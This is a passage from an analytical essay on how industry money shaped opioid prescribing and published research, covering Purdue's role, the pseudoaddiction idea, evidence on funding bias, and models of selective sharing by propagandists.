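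*The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*, an article for anaesthetists, adds that the Federation of State Medical Boards issued a policy encouraging opioids for chronic pain. According to the article, drug companies had paid for the Joint Commission's teaching materials and the federation's policy, or people on a company's payroll had written them. Congress's audit office reported in 2003 that Purdue had helped fund the commission's pain courses and was the only drug company allowed to distribute some of its videos. Many states also passed laws protecting doctors who prescribed high doses for long periods, so doctors had less reason to hesitate for fear of losing their licences.

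### Pseudoaddiction

The remaining obstacle was that some patients on opioids began to behave as though they were addicted, asking for more of the drug or for a particular drug by name. The idea of pseudoaddiction gave doctors a reason to raise these patients' doses.

David Weissman and David Haddox introduced the term "pseudoaddiction" in 1989, in a report on a 17-year-old with leukaemia, pneumonia and chest pain. His doctors had given him modest doses of morphine every four to six hours. After a few days he was asking for the next dose early, moaning and crying. Weissman and Haddox argued that he was in pain, not addicted, and needed better pain relief. That explanation is quite believable for a very sick boy in hospital, but others then applied it to people with ordinary long-term pain who were taking opioids at home.

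Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, searched the medical literature and found 224 articles that used the term "pseudoaddiction". None had tested whether the condition existed. In 206 articles, the authors accepted it without adding a new argument, and only the other 18 contained any new argument for or against it.

The proposed test could not reliably distinguish pseudoaddiction from addiction. If a patient's troubling behaviour stopped after a larger dose, the doctor was supposed to conclude that it had been pseudoaddiction. But people who are addicted also stop seeking a drug, at least for a while, when they get enough of it. A patient can also be in pain and addicted at once, which the distinction does not allow for.

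Of the 18 articles that added something to the discussion, 12 supported the idea and six questioned it. Four of the 12 disclosed drug company funding, and none of the six did. With so few articles, this is only weak evidence that funding influenced opinion. If the two were unrelated, all four funded articles would still fall on the supporting side about 16% of the time. The report that introduced the idea listed no company funding. The industry's part is easier to see in how the idea spread. Of the 22 articles that disclosed company support for the paper or its authors, nine named Purdue.

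By 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people was telling its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing an opioid disorder. Gupta and colleagues cite this as an example of an outside group repeating an industry claim, probably without knowing how weak its basis was. Some early supporters had second thoughts, and in 2011 Steven Passik and others wrote that doctors were using the term far more broadly than anyone had intended.

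### Guidelines and the groups behind them

*Drivers of the opioid crisis* (Spithoff, Leece and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 guidelines on opioids for chronic pain from the years when prescribing was at its height. It checked each for seven warning signs of bias and found 43 in total, an average of 3.3 per guideline. Four guidelines came from organisations that took drug company money and did not say so in the text. One had a co-chair who sat on the board of a patient group that got more than 90% of its funding from the industry.

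Only 13 of the 43 warning signs concern who sponsored the guideline or who paid its authors. The most common warning sign was a panel that did not include both patients and non-doctors, which was true of 12 of the 13 guidelines. Spithoff and colleagues measured the risk of bias but did not test whether guidelines with more warning signs recommended opioids more freely.

They found that a high quality score did little to rule out the warning signs. An earlier review had rated the same guidelines for overall quality, and its top-rated guideline, issued in 2009 by the two American pain societies, had five of the seven signs. The panel had reviewed the evidence systematically, and the abstract of *Clinical guidelines for the use of chronic opioid therapy* describes that evidence as "limited in many areas". Even a panel that is open about thin evidence may have to recommend something, and its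 members' leanings then matter more.

The same claims reached international guidance. In 2011 and 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) published documents on access to opioids and on treating pain in children. In May 2019 Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, two members of the US Congress, accused the WHO of repeating Purdue's claims and relying on people and groups with ties to the company. The WHO withdrew both documents that year. Palliative care organisations objected because dying patients in much of the world cannot get morphine.

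Some of the money went directly to societies and patient groups. In February 2018 the Democratic staff of a US Senate committee published figures obtained from five manufacturers, including Purdue and Janssen. Between 2012 and 2017 the five had paid nearly $9 million to 14 groups that represented pain patients or specialists. That averages roughly $100,000 a year for each group, a large sum for a small charity. The payments are better evidence of how the companies maintained the consensus once regulators had begun to push back than of how they created it, since it dated from the 1990s.

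### What the companies created and what they amplified

Undertreated pain was a real problem long before OxyContin. In 1973 the psychiatrists Richard Marks and Edward Sachar described hospital patients who stayed in pain because their doctors gave them too little medicine. *At a Crossroads*, a review of opioid policy, recounts that by the 1980s critics were asking why only cancer patients should get opioids. A doctor could have joined these critics after seeing patients suffer needlessly, without ever meeting a sales representative.

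The companies themselves organised the promotion by ranking and training the speakers, writing the template letters and helping to pay for the courses. In a plea agreement with the federal government, Purdue admitted paying doctors through a speaker programme to prescribe its drugs. It also admitted paying a medical records company to send doctors information about their patients that encouraged more opioid prescriptions, as Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. A doctor who saw such a message would probably have taken it for neutral clinical advice.

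Nobody can say how far prescribing would have risen without the companies' money. The movement to treat pain would still have existed, and doctors would probably have used somewhat more opioids than before. But the companies funded only one side of the argument. Portenoy said in a 2019 court statement that drug companies had provided very little for research into abuse and addiction between the 1980s and the 2000s. A doctor reading widely in those years would have found many articles on the undertreatment of pain and few good studies of what happened to patients after a year on opioids.

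### How the consensus broke

The claim about addiction became hard to sustain as fatal overdoses involving prescription opioids rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010. In 2007, Purdue pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead.

A 2014 review for a US government health agency found no studies that compared long-term opioid treatment with no opioids and followed patients for more than a year. Its lead author, Roger Chou, was also lead author of the pain societies' 2009 guideline, so working with a panel that had industry ties had not kept him from following the evidence.

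The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own guideline in 2016, with Chou as one of three authors. The guideline advised doctors to try other treatments first for chronic pain, to start with low doses, and to avoid exceeding the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day without good reason. Spithoff and colleagues cite a study that found the guideline reduced prescribing, although prescribing had already been declining for several years.

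The missing experiment, the SPACE trial, was published in 2018. Erin Krebs and her colleagues randomly assigned 240 patients at veterans' clinics in Minneapolis to opioids or non-opioid drugs for back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee. After 12 months, the two groups managed everyday activities equally well. The patients on non-opioid drugs had slightly less pain and fewer side effects.

The patients knew which drugs they were taking, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. But patients who expected opioids to be stronger should have reported more relief from them, which makes the result more convincing. The trial came 22 years after OxyContin went on sale. It was neither large nor unusual, and a manufacturer could easily have paid for one like it in the 1990s.

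### The harm done by the correction

Krebs's team left out people who were already taking opioids long term, so the trial could not show how to treat them. Many of those patients were physically dependent on the drugs, and stopping suddenly could cause withdrawal and severe pain.

Insurers, pharmacies and some states turned the CDC's 90-milligram advice into a fixed limit, and some doctors cut their patients' doses quickly or stopped seeing them. In 2019 "No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing", a paper by the team that wrote the guideline, argued that others were misapplying it. The FDA warned the same year that abrupt withdrawal had led to serious distress and suicide. The CDC removed the numerical thresholds from its main recommendations in 2022.

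A 2021 study by Alicia Agnoli and her colleagues in *JAMA* tried to measure the harm from dose reductions among patients on stable high doses. Patients whose doctors reduced the dose had about 9 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year, compared with 5 to 6 among the others. Some doctors may have cut the dose because a patient was already in trouble, which would make the reduction look more dangerous than it was. Even so, the result does not support cutting doses quickly as a safety measure.

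Some of the groups that protested against the CDC guideline took money from opioid makers. Their claims about harm therefore needed checking, and parts of those claims turned out to be right. Prescriptions fell, but the epidemic continued. By 2013 illegally made opioids such as fentanyl were already causing many of the deaths, and people who had first become addicted to prescribed pills were at greater risk of moving on to them. Mulvihill puts the epidemic's death toll since 1999 at more than 900,000.

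### The Purdue settlement

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The US Supreme Court rejected a settlement in 2024, and a new $7.4 billion settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid* (2026). Purdue paid about $900 million that day. The Sackler family, which owned the company, paid more than $1.5 billion and will pay the rest of its share over 15 years. Purdue's business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which is barred from marketing opioids.

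A federal judge had sentenced Purdue in the criminal case a few days earlier. The plea deal and a related civil settlement totaled $8.3 billion, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million so that more would go to the states and other claimants. Prosecutors charged no individuals in that case. Most of the money will go to governments for dealing with the opioid crisis. Individual victims can expect about $8,000 to $16,000 each, though some may get nothing because they cannot find prescriptions from decades ago. Colliander (2026) reports in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* that a bankruptcy judge refused at the end of October 2026 to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which is to help pay for the settlement.

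Purdue and the Sacklers must also make public more than 30 million documents about their opioid business, more than twice the number in the UCSF tobacco collection. Researchers will be able to search them for what Gupta and colleagues could not establish, such as whether Purdue paid particular experts before or after the articles that helped sell its drugs.

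## How much industry funding changes published results

Lawsuits have exposed the methods of particular companies. To measure the average effect of industry money, researchers gather many studies of one kind, sort them by who paid, and count how often each group reaches a conclusion that favors the sponsor. The difference between the groups is called the funding effect. It is moderate in drug trials and much larger in some sets of reviews on disputed products.

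### Drug and device studies

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues. It covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did.

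Allowing for chance, the ratio for results could plausibly lie between 1.17 and 1.37. For side effects, Lundh's team had only four papers, and the range of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether sponsored studies play down harm. Lisa Bero, the senior author, called the review "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Her description is stronger than the review's own grades for its evidence, which were moderate for results and low for conclusions.

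Not every field shows the effect clearly. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a link with positive outcomes and six did not. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients. Of the 40 industry trials, 32 (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 trials (64%) with declared independent funding. The difference was not statistically significant, but the ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly Cochrane's average. Eleven independent trials are too few to detect an effect of that size, so the null result is not evidence against one.

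Sponsors do even better in the trials that doctors cite most. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 of them. Industry had paid for all or part of 409, and 364 of those (89%) favoured the sponsor's treatment. However, doctors probably cite successes more than failures whoever pays, so most of the trials on such a list would be successes anyway, and the 89% is a weak guide to how much funding changes results.

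### Reviews of disputed products

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 reviews on the health effects of second-hand smoke. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 (94%) concluded that the smoke was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%), according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded the research.

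Barnes and Bero then tested whether other factors, such as a review's quality, peer review, topic or year, could explain the pattern. Only tobacco ties predicted the conclusion. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* gives the odds ratio as 88.4, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. The odds, which compare reviews that found no harm with those that found harm, were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest. Authors with ties were therefore about seven times as likely to find no harm. The estimate for review quality had a range from below 0.1 to 67.5, which is too wide to show whether quality also mattered.

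*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) compared systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain by whether their authors had financial ties to the food industry. Two researchers who did not know about these ties classified the conclusions of 17 reviews. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, making 18 in all. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with industry ties were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the other 12. Reviews with ties were therefore five times as likely to reach that conclusion, although with so few reviews the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 19.

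The sixth review with a declared tie found that cutting down on sugary drinks may help people manage their weight. It was funded by the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, which, judging by its name, had no commercial interest in sugary drinks. All five reviews with ties to soft drink or sugar interests, including Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and the sugar company Tate and Lyle, found no clear link between the drinks and weight gain. Most of the five called the evidence weak or inconclusive and did not claim that the drinks were harmless.

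*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (2016), by Daniele Mandrioli, Cristin Kearns and Bero, covers 31 reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Their *Correction* (2020) fixed a misprint in one of the main figures, and the table gives the corrected figure.

| What the researchers counted | With industry ties | Without known ties |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews finding second-hand smoke harmless | 29 of 31 (94%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |
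| Review conclusions of no clear link between sugary drinks and weight gain | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Reviews favourable to artificially sweetened drinks | 18 of 22 (82%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Trials favourable to infant formula additives | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

The gap is far wider for the three sets of reviews than for the formula trials or Cochrane's drug studies. One likely reason is that reviewers have more room for judgement than people running trials. But researchers chose these subjects because they suspected bias and the subjects were already controversial, so the gap is probably smaller in an ordinary set of reviews.

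### How a sponsor can get a favourable result without fraud

A company first influences the literature by choosing which questions to study, as the tobacco companies did when they funded research into causes of cancer other than tobacco. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study in which Alice Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of the projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% dealt with eating highly processed food.

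The next choice is what to compare the product with. A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials tested the company's drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. These trials can show that a drug works, and US regulators ask for placebo trials of new antidepressants. But doctors can't learn from such trials whether the drug is better than a competitor's.

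Even in a trial against a competitor's drug, the result depends on the dose of that drug. If a company tests its new painkiller against half the usual dose of an old one, the new drug will seem stronger. If it doubles the old drug's usual dose instead, the new one will seem to have fewer side effects. Either result can mislead even if the investigators measure and report everything correctly.

A company can also make a drug look better by choosing which outcome to emphasize. A painkiller trial might record pain after a week and after three months, as well as sleep, movement, mood and days off work. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of a false positive on each of ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The company can then present that outcome as the main result. Researchers can catch this only if they know which outcome the company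 had chosen in advance. S. Swaroop Vedula and colleagues used internal company documents to compare the plans for trials of the drug gabapentin with the published reports, and found that they did not always match.

Researchers can select data in ways that most scientists would not call legitimate. In 1995 a tobacco industry consultant published an analysis of Japanese couples that seemed to undermine a famous study of second-hand smoke. Eiji Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data, and ten years later he reported that the consultant had left out data that did not fit and that the full set led to a different conclusion.

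Finally, authors can spin their conclusions. Lundh's team found that conclusions matched results only 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in other studies. Of the 23 artificially sweetened drink reviews that had no industry sponsorship, only one had favourable results, but 15 had favourable conclusions. Across all 31 reviews, only one favourable conclusion came from authors without food industry ties. Authors with ties must therefore have written at least 14 of those 15 reviews, which a check of sponsorship alone would not have revealed.

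Personal ties seem to matter in drug trials too. Rosa Ahn, Salomeh Keyhani and their colleagues found that more than half of the lead investigators in a sample of drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reports that trials led by investigators with such ties were more likely to have positive results, even after the researchers accounted for who funded them.

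### Trials that never reach a journal

*Publication bias* is the tendency for studies with welcome results to be published more often than studies with unwelcome ones. It is usually hard to measure because there is no complete record of unpublished studies. Antidepressants are an exception, because companies seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA their trial results whether or not they publish them.

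In a 2008 paper, Erick Turner and four colleagues checked whether each of the 74 trials in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants had been published in a medical journal.

| The FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) seemed positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs still did better than placebo when Turner's team combined all the FDA's data, but the average benefit looked about a third larger in the published trials than in that data.

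Journals may share the blame for the missing papers. Turner's team could not tell how many the companies had never submitted and how many the journals had rejected. Unwelcome or dull results are slow to be published, whoever funds the research. Bero and a colleague interviewed scientists who studied second-hand smoke and found that statistically nonsignificant results took about two years longer to publish. But a company has an additional reason to withhold such results, and it often owns the data.

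### Why quality checks miss the effect

Lundh's team found no sign that sponsored studies used worse methods than other studies, although many readers rely on such a difference when they check a paper's methods for bias. Sponsored studies did as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, concealing the assignments, keeping track of patients, and reporting the outcomes they had planned. They reported satisfactory *blinding*, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment, 1.25 times as often.

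The standard checks assess whether a trial reliably answers its own question. The painkiller trial that compared the new drug with half a dose of the old one could pass all of them. An expert who knew the usual dose might notice the problem, but most readers would not. Nobody could tell from a published trial's methods section that the company had run two others and published neither. In that case, the set of published trials is biased, though each trial in it may be excellent.

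Greater openness has helped only partly. Siena and colleagues found that 92% of trials funded entirely by industry had a full protocol available, compared with 72% of other trials, and that industry trials were also more likely to share their statistical analysis plan. But only one of the 303 industry trials had already made its raw data available to outsiders, compared with 15 of the other 297. Readers could see what the company had planned but could hardly ever repeat the analysis, and in 113 of the industry trials, all the analysts worked for industry.

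The one warning sign Lundh's team found in the papers themselves was a poorer match between results and conclusions. A reader can check for this by comparing the numbers with the final paragraph, though that takes longer than reading an abstract.

### Do companies simply test better products?

The funding effect has innocent explanations. A trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, so companies have good reason to drop weak drugs early and test only the drugs likely to work. They can also afford larger and better-run trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit. *Unique aspects of clinical trials of invasive therapies for chronic pain* notes that industry sponsored all the recent large trials of electrical implants for pain, whereas many older studies were small or had no comparison group. Simple counts like Cochrane's cannot separate these explanations from bias.

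Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated the effect of funding from the quality of the drug for psychiatric drugs. Different sponsors often test exactly the same pair of drugs, so she compared trials within each pair. If funding had no effect, a drug should do about equally well against the same competitor whoever paid for the trial.

Her clearest example is Effexor, an antidepressant that the drug company Wyeth introduced in 1993 to compete with Prozac. Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. For another antidepressant, paroxetine, 47% of patients in trials sponsored by its maker responded to the drug and 31% to the placebo, a benefit of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker's involvement, the figures were 25% and 23%, a benefit of only two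 points.

Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the other treatments in the trial was 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved, and the drug was 73% more likely to rank first. Oostrom found that companies choose more effective drugs to test and weaker drugs to compare them with. Neither choice can account for the 49% difference, because she compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other.

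Better trials do not seem to explain it either. The result hardly changed when she adjusted for the trial's length, the dose, and the number, age and illness of the patients. A larger trial is more likely to produce a statistically significant result, but it does not make the drug look more effective on average. Adjusting for the drug's age reduced the effect by less than a fifth. Age could have mattered because companies run more of the early trials, when a drug may look better than it is by chance.

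Most of the effect disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Sponsors were more likely to publish a trial in which their drug had done well. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require companies to register trials before starting them. Registration makes an unpublished trial easier to notice. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

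The direction of the bias also depends on what the sponsor sells, which would be unlikely if industry funding simply produced better research. Oostrom found an effect of 83% when she compared trials funded by rival companies, about twice the effect she found when she compared company trials with independent ones. In the study of artificially sweetened drinks, all four reviews funded by competing industries reached unfavourable conclusions.

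Oostrom's results come mainly from antidepressant trials, and the effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant. Psychiatrists judge improvement in depression with a rating scale, which may leave more room for bias than counting heart attacks or deaths. Nobody assigned the trials to sponsors at random, so differences she could not observe may also have contributed.

The idea that companies back better products explains favourable results less well for reviews, because reviewers of the same question can read much the same studies. *Negative pressure wound therapy* cites a comparison in which industry-supported analyses were more favourable than Cochrane reviews of the same drugs. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues consider whether the independent reviewers of research on sugary drinks were the biased ones, but think this less likely because the best later trials in children supported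 a link between the drinks and weight gain.

The counts cannot show whether the money changes what reviewers think or goes to people who already agree with the sponsor. The sugar industry, for example, paid the Harvard nutritionists, who already agreed with it.

### Ties in research on social media and language

Researchers have recently begun to measure industry ties in technology research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, looking for authors who had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or collaborated with their employees. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified one from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie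 that the journal's rules covered.

This definition is so broad that an author who had once written a paper with a Microsoft employee would count as having a tie in a study of Twitter. But the search also missed a lot of funding. Public records included only 14% of the years of company funding that the team found on journal editors' CVs. The team also estimates that four papers in five had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, but that figure is less certain because the team extrapolated from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

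Industry ties were most common in research on why people share misinformation and least common in research on how platforms themselves work. This pattern could arise because companies prefer to fund research on users' behaviour over their own designs, or because scientists who study users need more help from the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. They also declare some small ties of their own, including Microsoft funding for a research centre to which two of them belong.

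*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 28% of 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, had at least one author from a company. In 2024 the share was more than a third. Readers can at least see these ties, because the papers list their authors' employers. Neither study compared the findings of tied and independent papers, so these fields have no figure comparable to Cochrane's 1.27.

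## How true but selected findings mislead a careful reader

A reader given an honest account of every published antidepressant trial would still have been too optimistic, because other trials were never published. The FDA judged 73% of the published trials to be positive, compared with about half of all the trials in its files.

Philosophers of science have used mathematical models to study how far omission alone can mislead people. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) had the tobacco industry in mind when they simulated a world where nobody fakes data or runs a bad experiment. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, they show that policymakers in such a world can still become nearly certain of something false while scientists settle on the truth.

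### Two actions and a propagandist

In one kind of model, doctors choose between two treatments. They know that the old one, A, works half the time, but not whether the new one, B, is slightly better or slightly worse. In the simulations, B is better. The economists Bala and Goyal devised this kind of model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science.

Each simulated scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it on a fixed number of patients, while those who favour A use A and learn nothing new from it. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds they give to B by the likelihood ratio of each result. A run ends when all the scientists favour A, so nobody is testing B any more, or when all are more than 99% sure that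 B is better.

Weatherall and colleagues added policymakers, who run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, listen to some of the scientists, and update on what they hear. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and wants the policymakers to prefer A. In each round, he sends every policymaker only the results in which B succeeded less than half the time. In this simplest form of selective sharing, he neither pays nor influences the scientists.

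### Five honest studies

Suppose B really works 60% of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it works 40% of the time. A success is then 1.5 times as probable if the rate is 60% (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as probable if it is 40%. Each failure cancels one success, so a study with *k* successes in *n* patients has a likelihood ratio of 1.5^(2*k* − *n*). Seven successes in ten give 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1 in favour of B. Four in ten give 1.5⁻², or 0.44, mild evidence against B.

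Unlucky results are common in small studies. In about 17% of honest studies with ten patients, fewer than half the patients will have a successful outcome. With 100 patients, this happens in under 2% of studies.

Suppose that a reader starts at even odds and the propagandist sends five studies, each with four successes in ten. Together they multiply the odds that B is better by 1.5⁻¹⁰, or about 0.017, so the reader's belief that it is better drops from 50% to about 2%. The reader's arithmetic is correct and every study is genuine. But a field would typically have to produce about 45 studies of this size to yield five with exactly four successes. Someone who saw all 45 would on average reach odds of more than a quadrillion to one in favour of B.

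### What a reader who knows about the selection should believe

The reader went wrong by treating the five studies as a random sample. The reader should have compared the probability that the propagandist could send five such studies if B is better with the probability that he could if B is worse. Both probabilities depend on how many studies he had to choose from. The table assumes that the propagandist sends five studies with exactly four successes in ten whenever he can find them, and that the reader knows this.

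| Studies to choose from | Chance of finding five if B is better | Chance of finding five if B is worse | Reader's belief that B is better, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 8% | 3% |
| 30 | 24% | 90% | 21% |
| 50 | 67% | 99.8% | 40% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | just under 50% |

If the propagandist had 100 studies to search, he could almost certainly find five against B whether or not B is true, so those five should barely change the reader's belief. If he had only ten, the same five are still strong evidence against B, even though he picked them. The reader therefore needs to know roughly how much a source left out, as well as that it was selective.

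A reader who knows how many studies were done can sometimes use the propagandist's selection to reach the opposite conclusion from the one he intended. Suppose there were 30 studies and he sent all five that came out below half. A bad treatment would have produced about 19 such studies. The number below half is enough to give odds of about a million to one in favour of B.

When many small studies all agree, that also suggests somebody is choosing them, because such agreement is improbable on either hypothesis. Even if B worked only 40% of the time, ten unselected studies of ten patients each would all show it working in fewer than half the patients only 1% of the time.

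### When the propagandist wins

The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations also hear from scientists directly, so the two sources push their beliefs in opposite directions. Which source has more influence on a policymaker depends largely on how many scientists that policymaker listens to.

In the worked example, B works 60% of the time and every scientist tests it on ten patients. A policymaker then has to listen to about 24% of the scientists for the evidence to favor the truth on average. If B works only 55% of the time, more studies point the wrong way and the others are less convincing, so the policymaker has to listen to 79% of the scientists, which few politicians or journalists could do.

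The simulations show the same pattern. Policymakers are harder to fool when they consult more scientists, when B is much better than A, or when studies are large. But adding scientists to the field can make policymakers easier to fool. If a policymaker can follow only ten scientists, the extra ones mostly give the propagandist more unlucky results to pass on.

A long scientific debate can also help the propagandist. Zollman found that scientists often do better when they share less, because they take longer to agree and are less likely to settle early on a wrong answer. But every extra round of research also gives the propagandist more findings to choose from. If his selection is swaying policymakers more than the scientists' own evidence is, policymakers are better off when scientists agree quickly.

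The simulations exaggerate the propagandist's power by letting a policymaker count the same unlucky result twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as realistic, since repetition does persuade people. When they reran the simulations without it, the propagandist still misled policymakers, but less effectively. In the worked example, ignoring repeats lowers the necessary shares from 24% to 19% and from 79% to 44%.

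### Running studies and hiding most of them

The propagandist can also pay for his own experiments, test B exactly as an honest scientist would, and publish only the results that make it look bad. Weatherall and colleagues call this *biased production*. A company that did not publish its unfavorable antidepressant trials was doing much the same.

A funder who wants to make treatment B look ineffective, and has a fixed budget, should run the smallest studies he can. Suppose he can afford 1,000 patients and B works 60% of the time. If he runs ten studies of 100 patients, there is an 84% chance that none will show B working in fewer than half of them, leaving him nothing to publish. If he runs 100 studies of ten, he can expect about 17 misleading results. With 1,000 studies of one patient each, he could report about 400 failures and leave out the successes. Nobody would take a one-patient study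 seriously, so in practice his limit is the smallest study that readers will accept.

Small studies usually serve a propagandist better than large ones, but not always. A misleading result from a large study is rarer but more persuasive. In an appendix, Weatherall and colleagues found that when B is only very slightly better than A, larger studies can be more likely to point the wrong way. This happens because very small studies often end in a tie between successes and failures, which is no use to a propagandist, and ties become rarer as studies grow.

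Selective sharing is often a better strategy for the propagandist than biased production. It costs almost nothing, and the shared studies are independent, so nobody can dismiss them as industry-funded. Biased production makes more sense when few independent scientists work on the question or when their studies are large. Under biased production, additional independent scientists always help policymakers, because the propagandist doesn't draw on their results.

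Universities and funders make selective sharing easier when they reward researchers for publishing many small studies. Weatherall and colleagues suggest spending the same money on a few large studies instead. That would leave fewer teams to check one another and make it harder to meet Miller's condition of social diversity. Weatherall and colleagues also suggest that scientists pool their small studies before publishing, which avoids this problem but needs more cooperation than many fields have.

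### Balanced reporting

A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987 the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues replaced their propagandist with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source and reports one result for each side in every round.

The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. In the worked example, a typical pair of ten-patient studies chosen at random multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 5, while a pair chosen for balance multiplies them by only about 1.5, because the journalist pairs every favourable study with an unfavourable one.

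### A source that never changes its mind

In these simulations, the propagandist cannot influence the scientists themselves. An earlier model, in Holman and Bruner's *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, put a drug company inside the scientific network. Doctors choose between two drugs and share their results. The company tests only its own, slightly inferior drug, reports success rates a few points too high, and never revises its position.

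The doctors can never settle permanently on the better drug. Once they have all switched to it, the company is the only source of new data on the worse drug, and its inflated results eventually persuade a doctor to switch back. That doctor's own patients then provide unbiased data, which corrects the error for a while. Six doctors used the better drug 42% of the time when each shared results with only a few others, and 63% of the time when they all shared results with one another, because one doctor's unbiased data then reached everybody.

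Holman and Bruner's real-world case is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. By 1954 four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and in the largest it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s. Until 1969, a free reference book with entries supplied by the manufacturers recommended DES for threatened miscarriage. Holman and Bruner think marketing is the only plausible explanation for why doctors used it for so long. Doctors' own experience may have contributed more than Holman and Bruner allow, since many threatened pregnancies continue anyway and a doctor could easily credit the drug.

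When doctors could learn whom to trust, each gave less weight to a source the more statistically surprising she found its results. With a large bias in the company's data, these doctors used the better drug 80% of the time, while doctors who had to listen to everyone almost never used it. A small bias served the company better because large exaggerations led doctors to discount its data.

This defence fails if the company has already shaped a doctor's beliefs, because she will find its results unsurprising and go on trusting it. She may also discount an honest colleague who has discovered something unexpected. In other work, O'Connor and Weatherall found that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently split.

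### Industrial selection

A company can also bias a field without hiding or inflating any findings. In *industrial selection*, it seeks out and funds scientists whose methods already tend to produce results it likes. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. These beats often came before heart attacks, so suppressing them might save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who proposed this idea, warned that the drugs could also make the heartbeat worse, and his group measured deaths. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

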